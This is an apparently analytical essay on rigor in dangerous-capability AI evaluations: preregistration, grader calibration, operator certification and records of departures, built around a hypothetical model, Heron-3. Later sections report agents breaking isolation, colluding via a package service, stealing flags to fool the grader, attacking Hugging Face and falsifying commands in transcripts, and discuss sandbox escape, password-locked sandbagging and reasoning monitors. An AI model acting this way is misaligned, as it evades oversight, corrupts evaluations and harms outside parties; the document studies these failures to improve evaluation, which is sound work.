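Preregistration means committing to a plan before collecting data. In most jurisdictions, researchers must register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance and get regulators to approve them. One reason is to prevent selective reporting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with positive results.

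Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a version for AI in *PREP-Eval* (2026). Evaluators set their goals, design the test, plan the project and register the plan before they go further. They may later change the plan or return to an earlier stage, but they document and justify any deviation. Carro and colleagues suggest that the protocol could also serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. That would suit a sworn attestation, because someone other than the developer would already hold a copy of the protocol that the supervisor swears was followed.

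Heron-3's developer can revise the plan before the run by issuing version 1.1 with a new date. Once the run has started, any change is a departure from the plan, however sensible. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* similarly discloses deviations that were discovered only afterwards, without treating them as amendments. Under the International Network's definition of preregistration, evaluators also review and approve a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable number later.

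American guidance is still provisional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft contains voluntary practices for defining objectives, running evaluations and reporting results. No final version appears to have come out by late November. On 24 November the agency released a different draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for comments until 22 February. It covers uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. A supervisor attesting that a run followed AI 800-2 should therefore name the January draft.

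METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether models have dangerous autonomous abilities, including tasks, elicitation guidelines and scoring methods. METR called it a "beta", version 0.1, and hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out the elicitation within a month. A developer can start from a protocol like this instead of writing one from scratch, but someone still has to specify the checkpoint, the budget and the other details of each run.

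The date on a specification also needs outside proof, because a company can backdate its own files. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI models, the researchers wrote their plan before the main experiment but never filed it with a registry, so they admit that readers have to rely on timestamps in the project's own repository. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) offers better evidence of timing, since Software Heritage, an archive of source code, held copies of the protocol from before the experiment. But the protocol required all sixty evaluations to finish before anyone saw a result, and the researchers disclose that this safeguard failed. Besides an archived copy to prove when the plan existed, an evaluation therefore needs other records to show whether anyone followed it.

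Some specifications for weapons tests will be too sensitive to publish. The developer could deposit a hash of the document with an outside body and keep the text private. A regulator that later asked for the text could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the document since.

### What a fixed plan might miss

A specification covers only what its authors thought to test, which may not include a new model's most worrying ability. METR's 2024 protocol lists risks that it would not catch, such as a model advising someone who wants to create an engineered pandemic, and recommends separate evaluations for them. A fixed plan can also miss important abilities within the subject it tests. If Heron-3 ignored the flag and broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, the grader would mark the attempt as a failure.

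The developer can still explore beyond the specification and report what it finds under a separate heading. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* does this with one unregistered analysis, labelling every figure in it exploratory. In a danger test, that label shouldn't be a reason to ignore a finding. One confirmed escape from the sandbox shows that Heron-3 can escape, even if no one planned to look for it. An unplanned search that finds nothing shows much less, because nobody fixed in advance how hard the team had to look, and it shouldn't be used to excuse a score above the threshold.

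This answers most of the objection, but the two kinds of work compete for the same staff. A team with a release deadline will finish the run that its supervisor has to swear to, and may never do the exploratory work. The developer could protect that work by specifying only its resources, for example two people for a week with the full set of tools, and letting them decide what to look for. If they discovered the sandbox escape, the next specification could include it as a task, and the developer would learn how often Heron-3 succeeds at it.

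## Calibration records for the harness and the grader

Heron-3's developer could follow its specification exactly and still publish a wrong score if the harness blocks a tool that the tasks need or the grader rejects correct answers. Before signing, the technical supervisor needs dated evidence that the harness and grader gave the right results on inputs with known answers.

A breath instrument is a single device with a serial number, but the instrument that measures Heron-3's hacking ability has four parts: the tasks, the harness, the grader and the serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run the model. Heron-3 itself corresponds to the driver's breath. The whole instrument can fail even when each part passes its own tests. For example, if an update to the serving stack cuts off long outputs, the harness will receive an incomplete command and return an error, and the grader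 will correctly mark the attempt as a failure.

Washington State Patrol's *Breath Test Program Technical Manual* (2023) requires technicians to recalibrate a breath-test instrument after replacing its fuel cell or infrared detector, after any software update that affects the analysis, and at least once every 12 months. An AI developer needs a similar list that covers new versions of all four parts. AI teams change their software so often that they should probably repeat the checks for every evaluation.

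### Calibration, verification and validation

JCGM, the joint committee that publishes the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines calibration as two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, including the uncertainty of both. The second uses that relationship to turn a reading into a result.

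Adjustment, unlike calibration, sets the instrument to report the known value. The Washington manual requires a different batch of solution for each. New Jersey's "CALIBRATE" command therefore made an adjustment, and the checks that followed it were the calibration. Fixing a bug in an AI harness is also an adjustment, so the developer still has to calibrate the harness afterwards, preferably on examples that the engineers did not use to find the bug.

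Verification means providing objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are adequate for the intended use. Suppose a specification requires the grader to agree with a human marker on 90% of attempts. A test that finds 92% agreement verifies the grader, but validating it also requires showing that 90% is good enough for a decision about releasing the model.

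ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to verify that it can perform an established method and to validate any method it developed itself. Most dangerous-capability evaluations would fall under the second rule. An accreditation body can formally recognise that a laboratory is competent to do specific tasks, but Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) point out in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that this recognition does not by itself qualify the laboratory to approve a product.

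### No national standard for hacking ability

The standard's clause *6.5 Metrological Traceability* requires laboratories to link their results to "an appropriate reference" through a documented chain of calibrations. New Jersey's thermometer was meant to provide this link. The chain often ends at a national standard, which a country recognises as the reference for assigning values to other standards.

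No country has a measurement standard for hacking ability. A score of 20% on Heron-3's tasks means something different from 20% on another developer's tasks, and there is no agreed unit for converting between them. A government could not just publish a set of tasks as the standard, because models might be trained on them and then score higher than their ability warrants.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that began in July 2026, avoids that problem by testing models on data their developers have not seen. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it offers no reference for dangerous capabilities. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes a draft NIST framework from August that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one common test.

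A measurement procedure can sometimes be used instead of a physical standard, according to JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*. AI evaluators could therefore agree on a fixed procedure and an open-weight model, and each score the model with it. An evaluator whose result was far from the others' would have reason to look for a fault. The agreed score would still only be a score on particular tasks, with no known relation to how dangerous a model is. And if every evaluator used the same harness software, they could all have the same bug.

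JCGM notes that even a proper traceability chain does not guarantee that a result is free of mistakes or that its uncertainty is small enough for the purpose. Under the NIST policy that Possolo and colleagues reproduce, the provider of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must assess that claim. A developer that describes its harness as "calibrated" should therefore name the reference it used and describe the calibration steps.

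### Inputs with known answers

In the simplest check, an engineer writes a script for each of Heron-3's 40 tasks that breaks into the target system and submits the flag. The engineer then runs each script through the harness with the same tools and network limits as the real run. All 40 scripts should pass. If four fail because the harness blocks a command they need, a model may be unable to solve those tasks. If the four are of average difficulty, a model that should have scored 22% would then score 19.8%, just under the threshold. The developer keeps each script's output and the grader's mark.

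A script with the answer built in may finish in a minute and never reach the memory limit that stops a model after several hours. At least one script should pad its session to the full budget of 2 million tokens before it submits the flag.

The opposite check runs an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. If it passes one, the grader accepted an empty answer or the task was already solved at the start. For multiple-choice tests, an agent that guesses at random is more useful. On 200 questions with four options each, it should score within about 6 points of 25%, and a much higher score suggests the grader accepts wrong answers.

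Washington's technicians also test the instrument with samples it must reject. When someone blows into it shortly after using mouthwash, the display must show "INVALID SAMPLE". Adding acetone to an alcohol solution must produce "INTERFERENCE DETECTED". Heron-3's specification counts forbidden shortcuts as failures, so its developer could plant a few attempts that use them, such as a script that copies the flag from a leftover file, and check whether the grader marks them as failures. Some evaluators use a language model to scan transcripts for cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking such scanners against human labels too.

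### A model with a known score

Scripts do not need the serving stack, so they can't test the whole instrument. To test all of it, the developer can rerun a reference model, an older model with a known score on the same tasks. Washington allows technicians to use an alcohol solution for only 24 hours after opening it, but a model's weights do not deteriorate, and the hash will show whether anyone has changed them.

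Suppose the reference model succeeded in 60% of 400 attempts last time. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p over n independent attempts, which gives about 2.4 percentage points here. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √2 times larger, about 3.5 points.

The developer might therefore accept any difference of up to 7 points. A working harness would fail that check about 4% of the time, which is tolerable. But a fault that lowered the reference model's true success rate to 55% would go unnoticed about 70% of the time. If the same fault also turned one in twelve of Heron-3's successes into failures, a true score of 20.7% would be recorded as 19%.

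The figure of 3.5 points is an upper bound, because both runs use the same tasks. The formula treats every attempt as having a 60% chance of success, but results vary much less between runs on tasks that a model nearly always or nearly never solves. If the reference model succeeds 90% of the time on 24 tasks and 15% of the time on the other 16, its average is still 60%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.3 points, so the developer could use a tighter limit.

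*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines "outcome consistency", C, as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. C is 1 if repeated attempts at each task always have the same result, and 0 if every task has a 50% success rate. In the example it is 0.58. Since p(1 − p) equals (1 − (2p − 1)²)/4, the standard error of a run of n tasks is √((1 − C)/(4n)). The developer can estimate this from the reference model's earlier attempts.

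All of this assumes that attempts do not affect each other. If an overloaded server slows a hundred attempts at once, the real error could be well above 3.5 points. More attempts will not fix that, but they do reduce random error. The developer has to establish the known score only once, so it can use a large run. With 4,000 attempts in that first run and 400 in each later check, the upper bound falls to about 2.6 points.

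A stable score may still be wrong, since a bug present in both runs will not show up as a difference, so the developer also needs an external score for comparison. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, because a server can run a degraded copy of a model without any obvious sign. The causes include quantisation, bugs in the serving software, and a misconfigured chat template, which is the formatting that marks who wrote each part of a conversation.

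The network suggests making this comparison on the exploratory tasks, but with only two to five of them, it would reveal little except a collapse in performance. A public benchmark with several hundred questions would be better, as long as the developer matches the prompts and settings used for the published score. Heron-3 has no published scores because it is unreleased. Its developer can instead test a released model on the same servers, and run the public questions on both the test servers' and the training team's copies of Heron-3.

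### Which tasks the margin of error covers

The smaller standard error is right for a reference check because the check tests whether the instrument has changed, and the tasks stay the same. It would be wrong for a claim about hacking in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the set might have included.

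For the reference model in the example, the standard error of one run is about 1.6 points on these 40 tasks, but about 6 points for the wider population of such tasks, because another 40 might be easier or harder. The supervisor can attest to the score on the 40 tasks. If the developer uses the 1.6-point standard error in a statement about the model's hacking ability, it claims far more precision than it has.

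Keller and colleagues also propose analysing results with generalised linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower margins of error. However, they require extra assumptions, and the evaluator can check only some of them.

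The method also separates variation between questions from variation across attempts at the same question. A set of the language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, but they answered each table question more consistently. The table questions are therefore the better choice for a reference check, because the same number of attempts would give a steadier score.

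### Checking the grader against a person

Suppose Heron-3's run ends with 76 successes in 400 attempts, a score of 19%. A person then marks a random 100 of those attempts by the rules in the specification, without seeing the grader's marks:

| | Person marks success | Person marks failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks success | 18 | 2 |
| Grader marks failure | 6 | 74 |

The grader passed two attempts that the person failed, and in both Heron-3 took a forbidden shortcut. The person passed six attempts that the grader failed. In those six, Heron-3 found the flag but added a stray quotation mark, and the flag-checking program rejected the answer.

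The grader and the person agree on 92 of 100 attempts, which would satisfy the 90% requirement. But a grader that failed every attempt would have agreed with the person on 76. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The grader passes 20% of the attempts and the person passes 24%, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76, or 65.6%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

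Neither figure shows which way the grader errs. Its sensitivity, the share of real successes that it passes, is 18/24, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of real failures that it fails, is 74/76, or about 97%. With these the developer can estimate the true success rate, much as an epidemiologist corrects for a screening test that misses some cases:

(reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.19 + 0.974 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.974 − 1) ≈ 0.23

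The correction moves Heron-3 from below the 20% threshold to above it. If the two and the six were swapped, agreement and kappa would be the same, but the corrected score would be about 14%. The calibration record should therefore give all four counts.

The sample of 100 contains only 24 real successes, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. With the specificity unchanged, those values would give corrected scores of 31% and 19%. The International Network mentions another technique, prediction-powered inference, which combines the grader's marks on every attempt with a person's marks on a sample. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the person's marks minus the grader's, averaged over the sample (4 points), and adds that to the grader's overall 19%. This gives 23% again, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Having the person mark more of the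 324 attempts that the grader failed would narrow the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from those.

The supervisor can't replace 19% with 23% in the sworn statement, because the specification defines the score as the grader's successes divided by 400. The specification should have required a minimum sensitivity, say 90%, and a test of the grader on attempts from the tuning set. The developer would then have found the quotation marks and fixed the program before the final run. A sample from the final run is still worth marking, since a grader that works on one set of tasks may be less accurate on another. People make marking mistakes too, so two people should mark some of the same attempts independently.

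### Measuring range

Washington's technicians check each instrument with four solutions, from 0.04 to 0.20. Those checks provide little evidence of how the instrument behaves at much higher levels.

The range over which a capability test gives reliable estimates depends on the difficulty of its tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its time-horizon suite, in which only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model always solved two of those five and never the others, its success rate on them would be 40%. Solving one more would raise the rate to 60%, past the 50% that defines the horizon. Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above 16 hours.

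Tasks that take people a long time may not be hard for AI models. NIST found that the difficulty labels question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. A suite with tasks of every length could therefore still lack tasks at some levels of difficulty for models.

Heron-3's developer can test the range with a second reference model. If a weak model scores about 10% and a strong one about 60%, the tasks can distinguish models below the 20% threshold from models above it. If both score near zero, the tasks are too hard, and a low score for Heron-3 would be weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

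### Checks before and after the run

Before recalibrating a breath-test instrument, a Washington technician runs one complete test to record its condition "as found". If the reading for a reference gas of about 0.08 is outside the range 0.072 to 0.088, the technician must stop and contact their supervisor. This is a check on the tests that drivers have already taken. An AI developer should likewise repeat its checks after the run, before anyone updates the software. If the reference model scored 60% before the run and 45% after it, something probably broke in between, and the supervisor may not be able to tell which of Heron-3's attempts it affected.

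The calibration record should contain the date of each check, the versions of all four parts, the reference model's hash, the limits and every result, including failures. Washington's manual is too lenient about recording every result, because at each strength of solution it lets the technician look at the first reading, stop to check the equipment and start again once without documenting it. An AI developer has no reason to copy that rule, because its harness can log every start automatically.

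A Washington technician can't return an instrument to service alone. A reviewer and the person who issues the certificate must both examine it and the supporting printouts, and the programme's commander must have authorised each of them to do so.

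## Training and authorising the people who run and grade the test

Breath-test programmes certify the officers who give the tests as well as the technicians who maintain the instruments. In Alaska, a new operator must take a course of at least four hours and score 75% on a written exam, according to the Alaska Scientific Crime Detection Laboratory's *Alaska Breath Test Operator and Supervisor Manual* (2023). The certificate expires at the end of the third year after the year of issue. To renew it, the operator takes a refresher course and another exam.

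Other programmes also test practical skill. The San Diego Police Department's *Breath Alcohol Instrument Operator Training Manual* (2017) requires a practical exam as well as a written one, and officers can't test drivers until they have finished the course. New York operators must demonstrate proficiency on each instrument they want to be certified on, according to the state's Wadsworth Center. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Approval of Courses of Instruction*, students practise on reference samples and on the breath of people who have been drinking.

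A certificate permits only certain work. In Alaska, a breath test operator can give tests, while a breath test supervisor, who has taken a 22-hour course, can also train operators and do routine maintenance. The state laboratory calibrates and adjusts the instruments. The Texas Administrative Code has stricter requirements for technical supervisors, who normally need a degree in chemistry, or in another science with at least 18 semester hours of chemistry.

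### Why four hours won't do for AI

Four hours of training may be enough for a breath-test operator because the instrument controls most of the test. San Diego's instrument prompts the operator through every step and gives no result unless the driver blows for six seconds, at 0.15 litres per second or more, and provides at least 1.1 litres of breath. The operator is also meant to watch the driver for the 15 minutes before the test, in case something leaves alcohol in the mouth. The instrument can't check this, so the test relies on the operator's answer when prompted.

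An AI harness has no minimum breath, so it produces a score however poor the elicitation was.

Suppose two teams tune Heron-3 under the same ten-day plan. The first team reads the transcripts and notices that Heron-3 often gives up on slow network scans because the harness stops any command after a minute. The team raises the limit, and Heron-3 then succeeds in 96 of 400 attempts, or 24%. The second team compares prompts but never reads the transcripts, and Heron-3 succeeds in 72 of 400 attempts, or 18%. The danger threshold is 20%. Both teams kept to the plan, logged every setting they tried and ran the final tasks as specified, so a supervisor could truthfully attest to either score.

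Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes similar problems in real evaluations. It says outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important issues, such as implementation errors or a surprising sensitivity to small prompt changes that the developer hadn't explored.

A careless breath-test operator can harm either side. The reading may be too high, for instance, if the driver still has alcohol in their mouth. In an AI evaluation, poor elicitation usually favours the developer, which may also employ the operators. But an operator who leaves an answer file on a test machine could make a weak model look dangerous.

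### A test with the settings withheld

The supervisor can't measure how well a team elicited Heron-3's capabilities, because nobody knows what Heron-3 should have scored. But the developer can test the team beforehand on a model whose capabilities are known.

An examiner gives the operators a reference model, as in the calibration check, but withholds the settings. The operators have ten days to find good settings themselves, using the tuning tasks and the usual budget. The examiner then runs the model with their settings on tasks the operators have not seen.

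Suppose the reference model scores 40% with default settings and 60% with the best settings anyone has found. The examiner might set the pass mark at 55%, so the team must recover three-quarters of the possible gain. With 400 attempts, a team whose settings have a true success rate of 60% would fail by chance about 2% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 50% would pass about 2% of the time. A team at exactly 55% has an even chance of passing. The result should therefore include the team's score as well as whether it passed.

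The 60% is only the best score so far. If a later team reaches 70%, the examiner should raise the pass mark, and teams that barely passed under the old one may need to retake the test.

Operators might also remember good settings from earlier work with the reference model. An examiner could avoid this problem by training a copy of the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. The score with the password is the known answer, and the team has to recover as much of that ability as it can without it. This usefully tests whether a team can bring out an ability by further training, although an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one nobody has thought to look for.

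A team that passes the test with one model may not do well with the next. A new model may need different tools, or a way of prompting that would have worsened the old model's results. But the test does rule out teams that can't get good results even from a familiar kind of model.

### What goes in the file

The people who work on an evaluation need different skills, so a single certificate for all of them would mean little. The developer could keep a competence file on each person, with their training, test results, the work they may do, the dates on which that permission starts and ends, and the name of whoever granted it. The rest depends on the role:

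| Role | Evidence of skill | Limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Task author | Earlier tasks that another author solved and reviewed | Does not tune the model |
| Harness engineer | Found faults that an examiner planted in a copy of the harness | Cannot change the harness during a run |
| Elicitation lead | Score on the test with the settings withheld | Cannot see the final tasks until tuning ends |
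| Human grader | Accuracy on attempts with settled marks; agreement with other graders | Marks only the kinds of task covered by their test |
| Subject expert | Qualifications and experience in the field | Sees only the hazardous material the job requires |

A task author knows the answers to the final tasks and could unintentionally pass on hints while helping with the prompts. The access records in the files therefore also help show that the developer kept the final tasks separate from the tuning.

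Alaska's pass mark of 75% would be too low for human graders, because a grader could pass while missing as many successes as Heron-3's faulty flag-checking program did. The examiner could instead give each grader a set of attempts that includes 50 real successes and pass those who miss no more than seven. A grader who misses a quarter of successes on average would have about a 5% chance of passing, while one who misses 5% of them would nearly always pass. The set needs real failures too, or a grader could pass by marking everything as a success.

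People may take more care when they know they are being tested. To check whether a grader stays accurate in ordinary work, the developer can mix in attempts whose correct marks are already settled, without telling the grader which ones they are.

Subject experts are harder to test. The Frontier Model Forum thinks assessors should combine technical skill in AI with expertise in the risk, such as biology for biological weapons or computer security for cyberattacks. But a doctorate in microbiology doesn't show that someone can tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker. Having two experts mark the same answers, as with the graders, would at least show how often they disagree.

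Some files will contain secrets. The Forum notes that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. The supervisor might not be allowed to see what an outside expert worked on. In that case, the expert's employer could sign a letter confirming the expert's clearance and the dates. The supervisor would swear only to having received the letter, since they can't vouch for its contents.

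Training and authorisation files are useful only if someone can match them to the work each person did. San Diego's instrument prints the operator's identity on the record of each test, and the police laboratory keeps a database of qualified operators. An AI harness can likewise log which account started a run or changed a setting, and the supervisor can compare the log with the authorisation dates. If the developer later discovers that a grader was careless, it can also find every score that depended on that person. New Jersey struggled to do this for its coordinator.

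### What California requires

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes California as the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to be audited.

The first law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry and, from January 2029, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An executive order has since brought the registry's opening forward to 2027, although Mondaq gives the deadline as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

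To register, an auditor gives the state its business details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of the auditor's methods, with trade secrets removed. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam. It must ensure that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to do it, but the law sets no method for measuring them. The state must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

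Licensed accountants count as meeting the competence duty if they follow their own profession's standards, which include a competence requirement. That is reasonable for checking a company's internal controls, but an accounting licence is no evidence that its holder can get a model to break into a computer.

The law would probably not cover most of the people who run dangerous-capability evaluations. Under the law, an AI auditor assesses a system or model on behalf of a third party, so Heron-3's developer could test its own model without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An outside firm that checked whether the developer had followed its published safety framework might be conducting a covered audit, because California requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. It is less clear whether a firm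 that only ran the hacking tasks would need to register.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the second law creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for bodies with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. Mondaq reports that the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. It could require something like the test with the settings withheld, or accept CVs as evidence of expertise.

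An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The commission would also have developed procedures for suspending auditors, taking into account any conduct that cast doubt on their competence. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups to help identify standards.

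Both laws regulate organisations and leave them to judge their own staff. If Mondaq is right that no other state had acted before California, probably no American state licenses the individuals who run or grade AI evaluations.

### Should operators need a licence?

One objection to a licence is that nobody has agreed what a good operator does. When AB 1405 came before a California Senate committee in July 2025, Laura Bennett of the state's Chamber of Commerce called it "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing. The bill proposed only a registry, and her argument is stronger against a licence, which would need an exam. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the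 Frontier Model Forum also says there are no technical standards for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models.

AI also changes faster than breath testing. An Alaskan operator certified in January 2026 can test drivers until the end of 2029. If an AI operator learned to draw out one model's capabilities in January 2026, much of what they learned might no longer help by the end of that year.

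A licence could also favour incumbents. The largest developers have the most experienced staff and the most computing power to practise with, and they would probably help to write the exam. Texas has roughly 6,000 certified breath-test operators from about 700 agencies, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Breath Alcohol Testing* (2024), so no single police force can dominate the programme. In AI, the Forum says, few outside organisations can conduct rigorous assessments. A licence that excluded even two or three of them could reduce outside scrutiny of developers.

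A proficiency test avoids some of these problems. Nobody has to agree on how to elicit a model, because each team chooses its own method and the test measures the score it achieves. The examiner can switch to a new reference model with each generation and let old results expire. If the model has open weights, a two-person start-up can take the same test as a large developer.

But the test is expensive. At 2 million tokens per attempt, the 400 final attempts could use 800 million tokens, before counting the ten days of tuning. Cutting the final attempts to 100 would save three-quarters of those tokens, but about 15% of the teams whose settings really give 60% would then fail by chance. A government that wanted small evaluators to stay in business could pay for the computing.

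Someone other than the team's employer should run the exam. In Texas, police agencies and colleges can teach the operator course, but the state's scientific director runs the exam. AI has no such office, but California could create a version of one for auditors without a new law, because AB 1405 lets the state agency adopt further standards of competence.

A compulsory licence would be a mistake for now, because nobody has shown that operators who do well on a test using last year's model will be good at eliciting the capabilities of this year's. Voluntary tests could produce that evidence if evaluators published their scores, including the failures. Until then, the supervisor can swear to who ran the evaluation and which test they had passed, on which model and when, so that an expert can judge whether a low score on the evaluation might be the operators' fault.

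## Recording departures and keeping custody of the results

A run can go wrong even with qualified operators and a good specification. A server may crash, or a contractor may leave a connection open. Any difference between the run and its specification is a departure, whether or not anyone intended it. A supervisor can still swear truthfully to a run with departures if the statement lists them. Departures are hard to find because the score usually looks normal despite them.

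Heron-3's run could go wrong in at least six ways:

| Fault | Likely effect on the score | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator loads the wrong checkpoint | Up or down | Hash logged when the model loads |
| Safeguard left on | Down | Refusals in the transcripts |
| Server runs a degraded copy | Down | Reference model's score; outputs that stop short |
| Attempts crash | Down, if they count as failures | Error codes; transcripts without an answer |
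| Network open | Up, if the model looks up answers | Network log; a test connection that should fail |
| Model exploits the scoring | Up, if the grader misses it | Transcripts of suspiciously quick successes |

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the prompts, the model's reasoning and commands, and the tools' output. Evaluators use the term "log analysis" for the systematic study of transcripts.

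*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much like Heron-3's, with ten attempts at each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The team, which included staff of the AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR, got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They then searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found only a few of the refusals because models refuse in many ways. A supervisor who relied on a word search could have wrongly attested that refusals were rare.

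Faults in the tasks can have a larger effect. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, or that the more capable models failed relatively often. AI judges then examined the transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On average, the 13 models passed all five attempts on 20.8% of the full set of tasks and 40.0% of the tasks without faults, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

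Because the search started from failures, it was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. A developer hoping for a low danger score could instead examine only the successes, looking for reasons to disqualify them. Heron-3's developer should therefore have the same people read random samples of both failures and successes, with the size of each sample set before the run.

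Log analysis is easier when the logs share a format. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) looks for tool failures, guessing and answer-formatting problems. It covers only benchmarks that run on Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, so one set of scanners could read every log.

### OpenAI's cyber evaluation of July 2026

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each a copy of a model with its own tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, though they could install software through an internal package service.

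The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many were stuck on unsolvable tasks and were looking for ways to fool the grader.

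People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders of the security response did not know how significant this was. The package service broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and then resumed the evaluations. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

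Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had not been monitoring the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so that estimate benefits from hindsight.

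A score from these runs would have been nearly worthless. The usual margin of error is valid only if attempts are independent, but these agents were pooling their work. According to OpenAI, most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. The agents believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so a stolen flag could have counted as a success.

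### What METR could learn from OpenAI's records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the machines had reset.

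Agents had also falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had successfully edited its transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. An AI developer should store its logs where the model under test cannot change them, even if the model gains control of its own machine.

OpenAI selected the transcripts, so METR needed a way to tell whether important ones were missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each. From this it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Heron-3's supervisor could do the same by picking random entries from the network log and looking for the matching commands in the transcripts, but this works only if different systems made the two records.

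METR had far too much text to read, so it relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an AI model can read transcripts competently even if it is unreliable as an agent, because looking for one behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. That may be true for a narrow question, such as whether Heron-3 refused, but it is less convincing for an open-ended investigation. A supervisor who uses an AI reader should swear only that a named scanner, with a measured error rate, found no forbidden shortcuts.

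### Anthropic's evaluations on machines that were online

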